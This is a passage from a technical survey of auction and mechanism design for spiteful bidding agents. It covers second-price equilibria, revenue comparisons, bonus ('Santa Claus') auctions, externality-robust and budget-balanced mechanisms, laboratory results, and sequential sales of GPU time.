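### Equilibrium bids in a second-price auction

An operator might also run an ordinary auction and accept that agents will exaggerate. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every agent is equally spiteful. If we scale the weights to add up to 1, an agent puts weight 1 − a on its own payoff and a on its rivals', which is the same as before with α = a/(1 − a).

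Suppose two agents both use a bidding rule b(v) that rises with value. If an agent with value v raises its bid by a tiny amount ε, this has two effects.

- With probability 1 − v, the rival has a higher value, wins and pays ε more. The agent values this at aε(1 − v).
- With probability ε/b′(v), where b′ is the slope of the bidding rule, the agent now wins instead of losing. It pays b for an item worth v, which contributes (1 − a)(v − b). It also takes the item from a rival with almost the same value that would have paid almost the same price, which contributes a(v − b). Together these come to v − b, which is negative because the agent bids above its value.

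In equilibrium the gain and the loss cancel out:

a(1 − v) = (b(v) − v)/b′(v).

Now try a rule that adds a fixed share k of the distance between the value and the maximum, b(v) = v + k(1 − v). Its slope is 1 − k, so the equation becomes a(1 − k) = k, or k = a/(1 + a). Therefore

b(v) = (v + a)/(1 + a).

This agrees with the equilibrium that Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis (2003) find in *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions*. They also prove that no larger change of bid is profitable, and they solve the problem for any smooth distribution of values on a bounded range. Agents with low values exaggerate most, because their bids are the most likely to set another agent's price, while an agent with the highest possible value bids its true value.

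The rule is the same for any number of agents. A small change in a bid matters only if all but one of the rivals have bid less, and the agent then faces the same choice as in a two-agent auction.

If α = 1/2, then a = 1/3, and each agent adds a quarter of the distance to the maximum. With a maximum of $12, A bids $10.50, B bids $8.25 and C bids $6. A wins and pays $8.25 instead of $7.

A winner can now lose money. If A's value were $8, it would bid $9, beat B and pay $8.25. With two agents, the winner pays more than its value with probability a/(1 + a), which is one in four here. So a second-price auction among spiteful agents is not truthful, and agents who make their equilibrium bids risk a loss, although an honest bidder still cannot lose money.

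In an ascending auction, Morgan and colleagues find an equilibrium in which agents drop out at their true values while at least three remain, because an agent that leaves at that stage doesn't set the final price. The last two then overstate their values, as in the sealed-bid auction. C would leave at $4 and B at $8.25, so the operator would earn the same in both auctions.

### Revenue when everyone is equally spiteful

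In a first-price auction, spite makes agents bid closer to their values. With three agents, increasing α from 0 to 1/2 raises the equilibrium bid from two-thirds to three-quarters of an agent's value. The table gives averages for three agents with values up to $12, calculated with Morgan and colleagues' formulas.

| α | B's bid in the second-price auction | Revenue, second-price | Revenue, first-price | Each agent's average payoff, second-price |
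|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 7.42 | 6.50 | 6.19 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 8.25 | 7.50 | 6.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 8.67 | 8.00 | 7.20 | 0.33 |

At α = 1/2, the second-price auction earns more than the $6.38 that the best possible auction would earn from selfish agents. The item still goes to the agent that values it most, because all agents exaggerate their values by the same rule. An operator that cares only about revenue should therefore prefer equally spiteful agents to selfish ones, provided they keep participating.

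When agents are spiteful, a second-price auction earns more than a first-price auction because an agent can hurt a rival by raising the price the rival pays, not only by taking the item. Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham (2007) find in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions* that this ranking holds for any degree of spite unless agents care only about their rivals' losses, in which case the two auctions earn the same. They also find that revealing everyone's value lowers revenue in second-price auctions and raises it in first-price auctions.

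In *Outperforming the Competition in Multi-Unit Sealed Bid Auctions*, Vetsikas and Jennings extend the analysis to auctions of several identical items where each agent can win one. The seller's choice between charging the lowest winning bid and the highest losing bid then depends on how spiteful the agents are.

An operator that wants to adapt its rules to α, the weight agents place on spite, has to measure it first, and it can't do so from first-price bids alone. Morgan and colleagues show that spite produces exactly the same first-price bids as a standard form of risk aversion, for any number of bidders and any distribution of values. They suggest observing the same people in first-price and second-price auctions, because only spite should raise bids in both.

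### Unequal spite sends the item to the wrong agent

Suppose A is selfish and B has α = 1/2. In a second-price auction, A can do no better than bid its true value. The same balancing of gains and losses gives B's best response to an honest rival, which is (v + α)/(1 + α) when the maximum value is 1. With values up to $12, B bids $8.67 for a slot it values at $7, more than the $8.25 it would bid against an equally spiteful rival. If A's value were $8, B would win, pay $8 and lose $1.

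Averaged over all values, the slot goes to the agent that values it less one time in six. These mistakes happen only when the two values are fairly close, so average welfare falls by just 22 cents, from $8 to $7.78.

Sharma and Sandholm (2010), in *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions*, try to solve the general case of two agents with different weights. Their bidding rules are the ones for equal spite, except that A's weight α_A is replaced by an "expressed" weight

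α_A(1 − α_B)/(1 − α_A).

With true weights of 0.3 and 0.1, the expressed weights are about 0.39 and 0.08. The more spiteful agent behaves as if it were more spiteful than it is, and the other behaves as if it were less spiteful.

The formula is correct for a second-price auction in which one agent is selfish, as in the example above, but not in general. Sharma and Sandholm illustrate misallocation with a first-price auction in which A has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 0.1, while B has a value of 0.7 and a weight of 0.7. By their formula, A bids 0.46 and B wins with 0.53. But under the same formula, A never bids more than 0.51, whatever its value. B could therefore be certain of winning with a bid just over 0.51, so its bid of 0.53 cannot be part of an equilibrium. The same error undermines their finding that first-price auctions earn more than second-price auctions when spite is very unequal.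 Their conclusion that unequal spite causes misallocation still holds, because the second-price example doesn't depend on the cases where the formula is wrong.

Their analysis of agents that know each other's values does not use this formula. Suppose two agents value an item at 5 and 10, and each has α = 0.1. The low-value agent would rather win than lose at any price below about 5.5, because losing leaves its rival with a large gain. The high-value agent would rather win at any price below about 9.5. In a first-price auction, every price between these two is an equilibrium, so the price depends on which agent is more stubborn. An ascending auction ends at the top of the range, and a descending one at the bottom.

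### Auctions that profit from spite

Some designers treat spite as a source of revenue. Tang and Sandholm (2012), in *Optimal Auctions for Spiteful Bidders*, derive the auction with the highest expected revenue by generalising the virtual values used to select the winner when agents are selfish. Two features of this auction look strange: bidders pay even if the seller keeps the item, and the seller sometimes pays losing bidders when the item sells.

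The first feature makes sense because a spiteful agent also benefits when its rivals get nothing, and the seller can charge for that benefit. But an agent that pays and receives no item has a negative payoff, so the auction isn't individually rational in the sense used for Theorem 1.

*Auction Revenue in the General Spiteful Utility Model* contains a more extreme design, in which nothing is sold. Suppose the operator knows that A puts a spite weight of at least 1/2 on B's payoff, and that no weight exceeds 1. It invites both to take part. If only B takes part, the operator pays B $204. If both take part, A pays $101 and B receives 50 cents. Staying out would lower A's utility by at least $102, whereas taking part lowers it by at most $101.50, so A takes part. B gains by taking part whatever A does. Since both take part, the operator never has to pay the $204. The operator can make these sums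 as large as it likes.

A spiteful agent can still take a loss when it is free to stay out, because staying out may leave its rival better off. Chen and Micali present the design to show how much even slight knowledge of spite can be worth to an operator. They don't recommend using it, and it assumes that A believes the threat and can afford to pay.

They also ask what a second-price auction is sure to earn when the operator knows nothing about spite. If the agents know all the values and weights, the lowest sensible bid for agent *i* is

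(vᵢ + αᵢm)/(1 + αᵢ),

where m is the lowest value among its rivals. Any lower bid is never better, whatever the others do, and sometimes worse. With values of 10, 7 and 4 and α = 1/2, the lowest sensible bids are 8 for A, 6 for B and 5 for C. Revenue is therefore at least $6, a dollar less than honest bidders would pay.

B may bid below its value because C might overbid. If B won at $6, it would gain $1. If C won at $6, C would lose $2, and B would be just as well off as if it had won, because it counts half of a rival's loss as its own gain.

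If the agents also realise that their rivals will avoid such foolish bids, revenue is at least the highest of the three numbers, $8. The guarantee is weaker if each agent knows only the distributions of its rivals' values. In that case, if the values are independent and each agent is equally spiteful towards all its rivals, average revenue can fall below the average second-highest value, but never below half of it. This result assumes only that agents avoid bids that are clearly worse on average than another bid, so it holds even when nobody can predict which equilibrium they will play.

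### Making lies expensive

Another approach is to punish lies so heavily that a slightly spiteful agent tells only small ones. In an ordinary truthful mechanism, a lie may cost nothing. Fiat, Karlin and colleagues (2012), in *Approaching Utopia*, call a mechanism c-strongly truthful if reporting r instead of the true value v costs an agent at least

½ · c · (r − v)².

The cost grows with the square of the lie, so small lies are cheap and large ones are expensive.

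For one agent with a value v between 0 and H, the strongest such mechanism lets the agent win with probability r/H when it reports r. The operator can arrange this by drawing a price uniformly at random between 0 and H and selling at that price if the report is at least as high. A lie costs the agent exactly (r − v)²/(2H) in expectation, so c = 1/H. No mechanism can achieve a larger c. An honest agent's expected payoff rises with its value at a rate equal to its chance of winning. Strong truthfulness requires that chance to rise by at least c for every extra dollar of value, and it can't rise by more than 1 in total. The same argument shows that no positive c is possible if values have no upper limit. For that case, Fiat and colleagues propose penalties that depend on the size of the lie relative to the true value and that weaken slowly as values grow.

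The mechanism for selling to several agents runs a standard efficient auction with probability 1 − δ and otherwise applies the random-price mechanism to one randomly chosen agent. For a single item, this is the mixture that withstood costless spite in the discussion of Theorem 1, where δ was 1%. Any weighted spite makes agents lie in this mechanism, but strong truthfulness limits how much they lie.

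Suppose A is honest and B knows that A will win. Raising its report by x gains B (1 − δ)αx in spite and costs it δx²/(2nH), where n is the number of agents. B's best exaggeration is therefore

α(1 − δ)nH/δ,

unless it reaches A's report first. With three agents, values up to $12 and δ = 1%, this is $3,564 times α. If α is one in ten thousand, B exaggerates by 36 cents. If α is one in a thousand, B would exaggerate by $3.56, which is more than the gap between its value and A's, so it reports just under $10 and wipes out almost all of A's gain.

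Fiat and colleagues prove a guarantee that also covers lies by several agents at once and other kinds of service with more than one winner. With values between 0 and 1, suppose that no agent's spite weight exceeds

εδ/(8(1 − δ)²n³).

If the weight each agent puts on the others' payoffs is within a limit, every agent gets at least 1 − δ times its payoff in an efficient auction with honest bidders, minus ε, provided no agent makes a bid that leaves it worse off than an honest bid whatever the others do. A similar bound protects the operator's revenue against agents that are too kind to one another. But with three agents and δ and ε both at 1%, the limit is about one in two million. An agent above the limit would give up a dollar to cost a rival somewhat more than two million dollars. Fiat and colleagues acknowledge that the weights must be extremely small, and leave open whether another mechanism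 could work with larger ones.

The operator can tolerate more spite by raising δ, but the random-price mechanism often leaves the slot idle. With δ = 1/2, the mechanism limits B's exaggeration to 36 cents even if α is 1%. Average welfare is then about $6.50, compared with $9 for an efficient auction and $6 for the free lottery, which is immune to spite of any weight.

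## Efficient auctions that are truthful only on average

If no agent's report can change what an honest rival ends up with, an auction can give the slot to the agent that values it most and still be as immune to spite as the free lottery. Such an auction breaks two premises that Aradhye and colleagues need for Theorem 1, because the operator pays agents that lose, and honesty is best only on average, given a known distribution of values.

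### Insuring agents against one another

A mechanism is externality-robust if no agent can change the others' expected payoffs by misreporting when everyone else reports truthfully. Bierbrauer and Netzer (2016), in *Mechanism Design and Intentions*, call this the insurance property because it insures each agent against the others' reports.

If an agent with weighted spite can't change its rivals' payoffs, it does best by maximising its own, as a selfish agent would. So if the mechanism is truthful on average for selfish agents, it is truthful on average for spiteful ones too. This holds for any size of α, even if the weight differs between agents, and the operator doesn't need to know the weights. The same reasoning applies to agents that wish their rivals well.

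Bierbrauer and Netzer mainly studied people who repay kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness. But their proof also applies to spiteful agents, because it requires only that agents act selfishly when they can't affect anyone else, as spiteful agents do. They also show that if some agents may be selfish and others may care strongly about reciprocity, then under fairly mild conditions an operator can rely on honest reports only if the mechanism has the insurance property.

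They show how to add insurance to any mechanism that is truthful on average. Let U(v) be the payoff that an honest agent with value v expects in the original mechanism. The new mechanism allocates the item as before, but an agent that reports r pays r if it gets the item and receives U(r) either way. An honest winner pays what the item is worth to it, so every honest agent ends up with U(v) for certain.

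The recipe doesn't create new reasons to lie. If an agent with value v reports r and wins with probability Q(r), it expects

U(r) + (v − r) · Q(r),

which is also what the same lie would have earned in the original mechanism. The operator's average revenue stays the same as well.

### A bonus for every bid

Bartling and Netzer apply this method to the second-price auction. The highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, and every bidder receives a bonus that depends only on its own bid. The bonus is zero for the lowest possible bid. Each additional dollar bid raises the bonus by a fraction of a dollar equal to the probability that a bid of that size beats all the others.

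For our three agents with values spread evenly between $0 and $12, that probability is (b/12)², so the bonus for a bid of b is b³/432.

| Agent | Value and bid | Pays | Bonus | Payoff | Payoff in the second-price auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |

The operator keeps $6.74, compared with $7 in the second-price auction. Averaged over all possible values, both auctions give the operator $6 and each agent $1.

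Suppose B raises its bid by a cent. Its bonus rises by a cent times its probability of winning, which on average offsets the extra cent it pays if it wins. The only other effect is a slightly higher chance of winning at a price equal to its bid. That helps B if its bid is below $7 and hurts it if its bid is above, so its honest bid of $7 is best on average.

Suppose B bids $9.99 out of spite. A still pays $10 and receives $2.31. If B bids $11 instead, A loses the slot but keeps its bonus, so A's payoff is again $2.31. An honest bid of $7 would have earned B 79 cents. If B doesn't know the others' values, bidding $9.99 lowers its expected payoff by 56 cents and doesn't harm A. Even B and C together can't hurt an honest A, whether or not they know A's value. This is more protection than externality-robustness requires, since its definition covers only expected payoffs and agents that act alone.

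The agent with the highest value gets the slot. The auction is individually rational, because an honest agent's payoff is its bonus, which is never negative. It also treats agents alike. If A and B both value the slot at $10, the operator can toss a coin, and both will end up with $2.31 whoever wins.

John Riley and William Samuelson described the same rule in 1981 under the name "Santa Claus auction", as an example of an unusual auction that raises the same average revenue as standard ones. They did not consider how it affects spiteful bidding.

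This protection covers only preferences about payoffs. If B's owner wants to keep the GPU hour from A because A would use it to finish a competing product, a bonus for A doesn't weaken that motive, and B would have a reason to overbid, as in any other auction that sells to the highest bidder. Bartling and Netzer acknowledge that their notion of robustness doesn't cover preferences about who gets the item.

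### What the auction gives up

Bidding truthfully is no longer an agent's best strategy once it knows what its rivals will bid. In Bartling and Netzer's main example, two bidders have values drawn uniformly from the whole numbers 1 to 100, and a bid of k earns a bonus of k(k − 1)/200. A bidder with a value of 80 that bids 80 gets only the bonus of 31.60. If it knows that its rival will bid 10, it can bid 11, win an item worth 80 for 11, and collect a bonus of 0.55, for a total payoff of 69.55.

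A bidder that knows it will lose can also gain by lying. If its value is 10 and it knows its rival has bid 80, it earns a bonus of 0.45 by bidding honestly and 30.81 by bidding 79. In both cases the liar's gain comes from the operator, and an honest rival's payoff doesn't change.

The value of the bonus auction depends on what the agents know. If they can predict one another's bids, the second-price auction is undermined by spite and the bonus auction by self-interest. If they know only the distribution, agents who do harm only when it costs them nothing don't damage the second-price auction. The bonus auction is therefore a clear improvement only when agents know little about one another and would pay to do harm.

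No efficient mechanism can avoid this problem while protecting agents so thoroughly. Efficient mechanisms that are ex-post truthful for selfish agents all belong to the Groves family, in which A's payoff is the slot's value to whoever gets it, plus an amount that doesn't depend on A's report. Suppose B's value rises from 6 to 9 while C's stays below 6, and A's payoff must stay constant. If A's value is 10, A gets the slot either way, so the extra amount must stay the same. If A's value is 5, B gets the slot and its value to the winner rises by 3, so the extra amount must fall by 3. The extra amount can't do both, because it doesn't depend on A's report.

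Bartling and Netzer describe a trade-off between dominant strategies and externality-robustness. But an operator can have both if each agent needs protection only on average over its own possible values. For example, agents A and B, with values between $0 and $12, compete in a second-price auction. In addition to the auction price, the operator charges each agent a fee of (12 − m)²/24, where m is the rival's bid, and gives each agent $2 back. The fee equals the agent's average gain in the auction against a rival bid of m. If B bids more, A's expected gain and A's fee fall by the same amount. Average revenue is unchanged, and honesty is still a dominant strategy for a selfish agent because its own report doesn't affect its fee.

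This version isn't individually rational, though. If both agents value the slot at nothing, each pays $6 and gets $2 back. A refund of $6 would fix that, but the operator would then lose $4 on average. B can also still hurt A if it knows A's value.

The bonus auction avoids such losses by paying losers, which Theorem 1 doesn't allow. It must pay them because if losers received nothing, an agent that might lose could have a constant payoff only if its payoff from winning were also zero. Winners would then have to pay their full value, as in a first-price auction with honest bids, and they would do better to bid less.

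The operator must also know the distribution of values to set the bonuses. If it uses the bonuses for values up to $12, but all three agents' values only go up to $6, the bonuses are too small. An agent with a value of $5.50 that expects honest rivals then does best by bidding $4. If it wins at that price, it gains an extra $1.50, which a spiteful rival can take away.

Finally, the operator can lose money in some cases. Suppose the possible values are 1, 2 and 3, with probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%. A bidder with a value of 3 can probably win with a low bid, so it needs a large bonus to bid honestly. The bonus for a bid of 3 is 1.85, so if both agents bid 3, the operator collects 3 and pays out 3.70. With values from 1 to 100, the operator doesn't lose money even in the worst case, which is two bids of 100. The winner pays 100 and the bonuses total 99, so the operator keeps 1.

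### The auction in the laboratory

Bartling and Netzer tested the two-bidder version of their auction, with values from 1 to 100, on 272 students in Zurich. Each student played 24 rounds of one type of auction. In the human treatments, students faced a new, randomly chosen opponent in each round. In the computer treatments, the opponent was a program that replayed bids from earlier human auctions, so nobody could lose money through a student's spite.

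| | Second-price auction | Auction with bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Average overbidding against a person | 5.1 | −0.4 |
| Average overbidding against a computer | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Item went to the higher value (human treatments) | 89.3% | 90.1% |
| Average revenue (human treatments) | 38.04 | 34.04 |

In the second-price auction, overbidding fell by more than half when the opponent was a computer, which suggests that much of it was spite. Students did not bid more against people in the bonus auction, so the drop is unlikely to come from enjoying a win only against people. The remaining 1.9 points of overbidding may come from something else, such as confusion or joy of winning against any opponent.

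In the second-price auction against a person, students overbid by about 1.7 points less for each additional puzzle they solved on a test of abstract reasoning. The other three treatments showed no significant relationship. If the weaker students had simply been confused, they should have overbid against the computer too. Bartling and Netzer suggest that the test scores partly reflect how cooperative people are, since other studies have linked such scores to generosity. That is possible, but the scores are an indirect measure of spite.

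Students' bids were more scattered in the bonus auction than in the second-price auction, and the average of −0.4 reflects high and low bids cancelling out rather than honest bidding. Honesty is harder to recognise as the best choice in the bonus auction, because whether it is best depends on what the opponent does, and the students had to consult a table of bonuses. This may be why the item went to the right bidder no more often than in the second-price auction, even though the spite had apparently gone.

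The operator earned about 10% less in the bonus auction than in the second-price auction, a borderline statistically significant difference. If everyone had bid honestly, the operator would have earned about 33.8 on average in either auction, so the second-price auction earned more because people overbid. An operator that cares only about revenue would have more reason to use the bonus auction if the bidders owned shares in one another, because a bidder that profits from a rival's success wants to keep the price low.

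### Trade between a buyer and a seller

The same method works when one agent already owns the item. Bierbrauer and Netzer consider a seller whose cost is either 0 or 80 and a buyer whose value is either 20 or 100, with all four combinations equally likely. Trade is worthwhile unless the value is 20 and the cost is 80. As in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, efficient trade requires a subsidy, which must average at least 5 here. The table compares a standard mechanism that needs only this minimum subsidy with its externality-robust counterpart.

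| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Standard: buyer's payoff | Standard: seller's payoff | Robust: buyer's payoff | Robust: seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | −2.5 | 27.5 | 0 | 40 |
| 20 | 80 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 | 80 | 27.5 | −2.5 | 40 | 0 |

In the standard mechanism, a buyer with a value of 100 expects a payoff of 40 whether it is honest or claims a value of 20, but the lie lowers the seller's expected payoff from 25 to 15. A spiteful buyer can therefore hurt the seller without lowering its own expected payoff, even though it doesn't know the seller's cost. This happens because there are only two possible values and the mechanism gives the buyer just enough to make honesty no worse than lying.

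In the robust mechanism, the buyer's lie doesn't affect the seller. An honest seller gets 40 if its cost is 0, and nothing otherwise. The average subsidy is still 5, but the outsider now pays 20 in two of the four cases and receives 20 in one. In return, no honest agent ever loses money.

Bierbrauer, Ockenfels and colleagues (2016) studied a similar problem in the laboratory in *Robust Mechanism Design and Social Preferences*. They required honesty to be best even when the buyer and seller know each other's value and cost, and they let the traded quantity vary. Their mechanism for selfish people maximises the seller's expected profit and leaves a buyer with a high value almost indifferent between reporting it honestly and understating it. In the experiment, such a buyer lost €0.02 by understating, while the seller lost €1.13 if the seller's cost was low and €0.34 if it was high.

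Of 63 buyers, 8 understated a high value when facing a low-cost seller, and 10 did so when facing a high-cost seller. Under a robust version of the mechanism, where the buyer's report couldn't affect an honest seller's payoff, the counts fell to 1 and 2 of 64. With two cents at stake, the understating is evidence for a weak form of weighted spite, but it could equally be envy, since the sellers earned more than the buyers in every case. The robust version removes the incentive to understate under either motive.

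The robust mechanism also gives up some efficiency. Under it, a buyer with a low value and a seller with a low cost trade 2 units, compared with 3.5 under the mechanism for selfish people and 5 if trade were fully efficient. Sellers earned 4.77 on average under the robust mechanism and 4.82 under the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Bierbrauer and colleagues calculate that the robust mechanism would earn more only if over 38% of buyers understated high values, but only about 14% did.

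They then tried a compromise that protects the seller from the buyer but not vice versa, because buyers had told almost all the lies. If everyone is selfish, this costs the seller nothing in theory, provided the budget only has to balance on average. In the experiment, it performed significantly better than the mechanism designed for selfish people. An operator that knows which agents are tempted to do harm can therefore save money by protecting only their potential victims.

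### Groups that balance their own budget

All these mechanisms need an outsider to collect or pay the difference. Suppose instead that A and B own the GPU jointly and have to settle its use between themselves. The mechanism that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet proposed for selfish agents makes each agent pay the other an amount based on the reports. With values between $0 and $12, the agent with the higher report a gets the slot and pays the other, whose report is b,

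(a² − b²)/24.

If A reports $10 and B reports $7, A pays about $2.13. Bierbrauer and Netzer prove that, with two agents, this type of mechanism has the insurance property. If A reports more, B gets the slot less often but receives more money. These effects cancel on average over B's possible values, so B's expected payoff is $4 whatever A reports. The protection would fail if A knew B's value.

The standard version of the mechanism has the insurance property for larger groups only under an extra symmetry condition. Daske and March remove that condition by having every pair of agents make such payments to each other. The group then allocates efficiently and balances its budget, and no agent has a reason to lie out of spite.

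Some agents may still refuse to take part. If B already owns the slot and A wants to buy it, efficient trade without a subsidy would leave some agents expecting to do worse than if they stayed out. Daske and March prove that a group of three or more can avoid this if its members have private information about how much they care about one another. Such a group can resolve any allocation problem efficiently, with a balanced budget, and with every agent expecting to gain by taking part.

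Their solution adds a side game unrelated to the item. In a version of their simplest example, A and B are each equally likely to be selfish or spiteful, and only the agent itself knows which. A spiteful agent puts a spiteful weight of 0.4 on the other's payoff. C balances the budget, and neither A nor B cares how C fares. A and B each report whether they are spiteful, and their reports determine the following payments.

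| A's report | B's report | A receives | B receives | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 5 | 5 | −10 |
| Spiteful | Selfish | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Selfish | Spiteful | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Spiteful | Spiteful | −5 | −5 | 10 |

A selfish A does better by reporting that it is selfish, whatever B reports, and expects to gain $1. A spiteful A does better by reporting that it is spiteful. It then expects to lose $1, but B expects to lose $4, which is worth $1.60 to A, so A values the outcome at a net gain of 60 cents. The same is true of B.

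C breaks even on average and can charge A and B 50 cents each to play, which they will still want to do because the fee takes only part of their gain. If the group multiplies all the payments by a hundred, the gains and the possible fees also grow a hundredfold. With large enough stakes, the side game can make up for whatever an agent expects to lose in the main allocation. In the sale with values between $0 and $12, for example, C could use its fees to pay the $2 subsidy that efficient trade requires.

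This reverses the classical result by assuming that agents have different feelings about one another. Such agents can gain from a game that only moves money around, just as people with different tastes can gain from exchanging goods, whereas selfish agents cannot. Bierbrauer and Netzer had found another way around the impossibility, but it works only if everyone is known to return kindness, so it fails if even one agent might be selfish or simply spiteful.

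The theorem requires each agent's spite weight to be below 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of agents, so below 1/2 with three agents and below 1/10 with eleven. An agent above the limit would rather have every agent, itself included, lose a dollar than keep it. For weights between 1/(2n − 3) and this limit, the item still goes to the agent that values it most, but every agent might prefer some other outcome once spite is taken into account.

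A more serious limitation is that the payments may have to be very large. If the two possible weights in the example were 0 and 0.01 instead of 0 and 0.4, the game would need payments of about $200 for each agent to expect a gain of $1. If everyone knew the weights exactly, this kind of game could not work. Daske and March acknowledge that limited budgets restrict their method and that agents who dislike risk would be harder to attract. The agents must also learn one another's payoffs afterwards and care about money won or lost in the side game.

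Participating is worthwhile only on average. In the example, two spiteful agents that meet lose $5 each, so the mechanism isn't individually rational in the strict sense of Theorem 1.

No such side game exists with only two agents and a balanced budget. Any money one agent receives comes from the other. Each agent cares more about its own dollar than about the other's, so it would agree to play only if it expected to receive money. However the agents feel about each other, they can't both expect that unless a third party puts money in.

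Daske and March point out that the side game is also a money pump, meaning that an outsider can use it to extract money from the group without risking any of its own. The spiteful agents pay willingly. But if an agent is spending a selfish owner's money, the owner would want the agent to report that it is selfish, because that earns $1 on average, while admitting spite loses $1. If every owner insisted on this, C would have to pay out $10 each time.

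## Several items and identical units

An operator usually has more than one GPU slot to sell, so a spiteful agent that is indifferent between two bundles can take the one its rival wants. It can't do this when there is only one slot, because it can then be indifferent only between buying at a price equal to its value and buying nothing.

### Two slots that B likes equally

The most natural extension of a threshold mechanism is what Aradhye and colleagues call a cluster mechanism. Agents take turns in a fixed order, and each faces a fixed price for every bundle. On its turn, an agent gets the remaining bundle that is best for it according to its report. Aradhye and colleagues show with a two-item example that this mechanism is not spite-free truthful. In the example, given here with dollar figures, B goes first and neither agent has any use for both slots.

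| | Morning slot | Evening slot |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 5 | 6 |
| B's value | 5 | 6 |
| A's value | 5 | 9 |

B gains nothing from either slot, and the tie-breaking rule gives it the morning slot. A then buys the evening slot for $6 and gains $3. But B could falsely report values of $0 for the morning slot and $7 for the evening slot. B would then get the evening slot for $6 and still gain nothing, while A would pay exactly what the morning slot is worth to it and lose its $3 gain.

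A better tie-breaking rule doesn't help. Giving ties to the earliest agent works for a single slot, but with two slots, the choice that hurts A depends on what A wants. Suppose B would gain $2 from either slot, while A would gain $3 from the evening slot and $1 from the morning slot. If the rule leaves the evening slot to A, B can claim to prefer it, which costs A $2. To prevent this, the rule would have to give B whichever slot A wants more, and then A would pretend to prefer the morning slot to get the evening one.

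Ties almost never happen if values can be any number, but they are common if values and prices are whole dollars. The operator could avoid ties by reserving each item for one agent, or by selling everything as a single bundle through an ordinary threshold mechanism. Both methods are spite-free truthful, but Aradhye and colleagues acknowledge that they may not allocate the items well.

### Selling items one after another

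In a sequential mechanism, the operator sells the items one at a time, and each agent has a single fixed price per item. Each item goes to the first agent in the order whose holdings would rise in value by at least that agent's price if the item were added.

This can fail even when agents are selfish. Suppose an agent needs two GPU-hours to finish a job worth $12 to it, and the price is $5 an hour. If the agent honestly reports that one hour alone is worth nothing, it doesn't get the first hour, and then it doesn't get the second for the same reason. If it claims that one hour alone is worth $6, it gets both for $10 and gains $2.

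Selling items in sequence can also reward misreporting, even when the items don't complement each other. Suppose an agent can use only one of two slots, each priced at $5, and values the first at $7 and the second at $9. If it reports honestly, it gets the first slot and gains $2. The second slot would then add only $2 of value, less than its price, so the agent doesn't get it. If the agent had reported $0 for the first slot, it could have gotten the second and gained $4.

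### Identical units with diminishing values

Neither failure can occur if the items are identical and each further unit is worth no more to an agent than the one before. Aradhye and colleagues show in their Theorem 2 that every sequential mechanism is then individually rational, ex-post truthful and spite-free truthful.

With identical units, a sequential mechanism amounts to letting the agents buy in a fixed order, each at its own fixed price per unit. An agent with price t wants every unit that adds at least t to its value, and it gets as many of these as are left.

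Suppose the operator has four GPU-hours. B goes first at $5 an hour and A second at $6 an hour. B's first hour is worth $9 to it, and its next three add $6, $5 and $2. For A, the figures are $10, $8, $7 and $3. The table shows the outcome for each number of hours B could get by changing its report.

| Hours B takes | B's payoff | Hours A buys | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
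| 2 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 (honest) | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

B can hurt A only by taking the fourth hour, which means paying $5 for something worth $2. An agent with costless spite wouldn't do that, but one with weighted spite would if its α were above 3/4.

B's third hour is worth exactly its price, so B is indifferent to buying it. The mechanism gives B that hour when B is honest, and the only other choice that leaves B's payoff at $5 is to take two hours, which helps A. The same holds with more agents, because if B leaves an extra unit, the next agent either buys it or passes it on, and nobody further down the order is worse off.

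As with a single slot, the units don't always go to the agents that value them most. The honest outcome is worth $30 in total, but giving three hours to A and one to B would be worth $34.

Theorem 2 doesn't rule out non-sequential mechanisms for identical units. Aradhye and colleagues suggest one in which each agent's price rises with each additional unit it buys.

### What is known when items differ

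For items in general, Aradhye and colleagues give only necessary conditions (Theorem 3). In any individually rational and spite-free truthful mechanism, an agent's report can't change the price it pays for a given bundle, and the agent must get a bundle that its report makes best for it at the prices it faces. Suppose A faces prices of $4 for one slot, $3 for another and $6 for both, and values the slots at $3.50 and $2.75 respectively. Neither slot is worth buying alone, but together they are worth $6.25 to A, so the mechanism must sell it both.

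These conditions also hold when agents are selfish. Spite adds a further condition, which Aradhye and colleagues prove for two agents. With K items in total, A can face at most

2^(K − m)

different prices for a particular bundle of m items. The formula counts the possible bundles that B could get from the remaining items. If B could change A's price while keeping its own bundle the same, its own payment would also stay the same, and so it could hurt A for free. With one item, the formula gives a single fixed price, as in Theorem 1. With two items, A's price for the first can take two values, depending on whether B gets the second, and A's price for the pair is fixed.

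Theorem 3 doesn't determine which bundle an indifferent agent gets, which is the case where the cluster mechanism fails. The theorem also doesn't limit the number of prices when there are three or more agents. The full set of spite-free truthful mechanisms for several items is therefore unknown, and so is the best one.

### How losing bids raise a rival's price

The standard efficient auction for several items extends the second-price auction. Each winner pays the total value its participation takes from the other bidders, calculated from their reports. In the example with four GPU-hours, A wins three hours and B wins one. A's three hours would have been worth 6 + 5 + 2 = $13 to B, so A pays $13 and gains $12. B pays $3 and gains $6.

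But B could claim that its second, third and fourth hours are worth $6.99 each. A would still win three hours but would pay $20.97 and gain only $4.03, while B's payoff would stay at $6. B can set A's price anywhere up to about $21 by varying those losing bids, but Theorem 3 allows at most two prices for a given set of three hours.

As in the second-price auction, this is risky if B doesn't know A's values. If A valued its third hour at only $6.50, B would win a second hour and pay an extra $6.50 for something it values at $6.

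### The combinatorial clock auction

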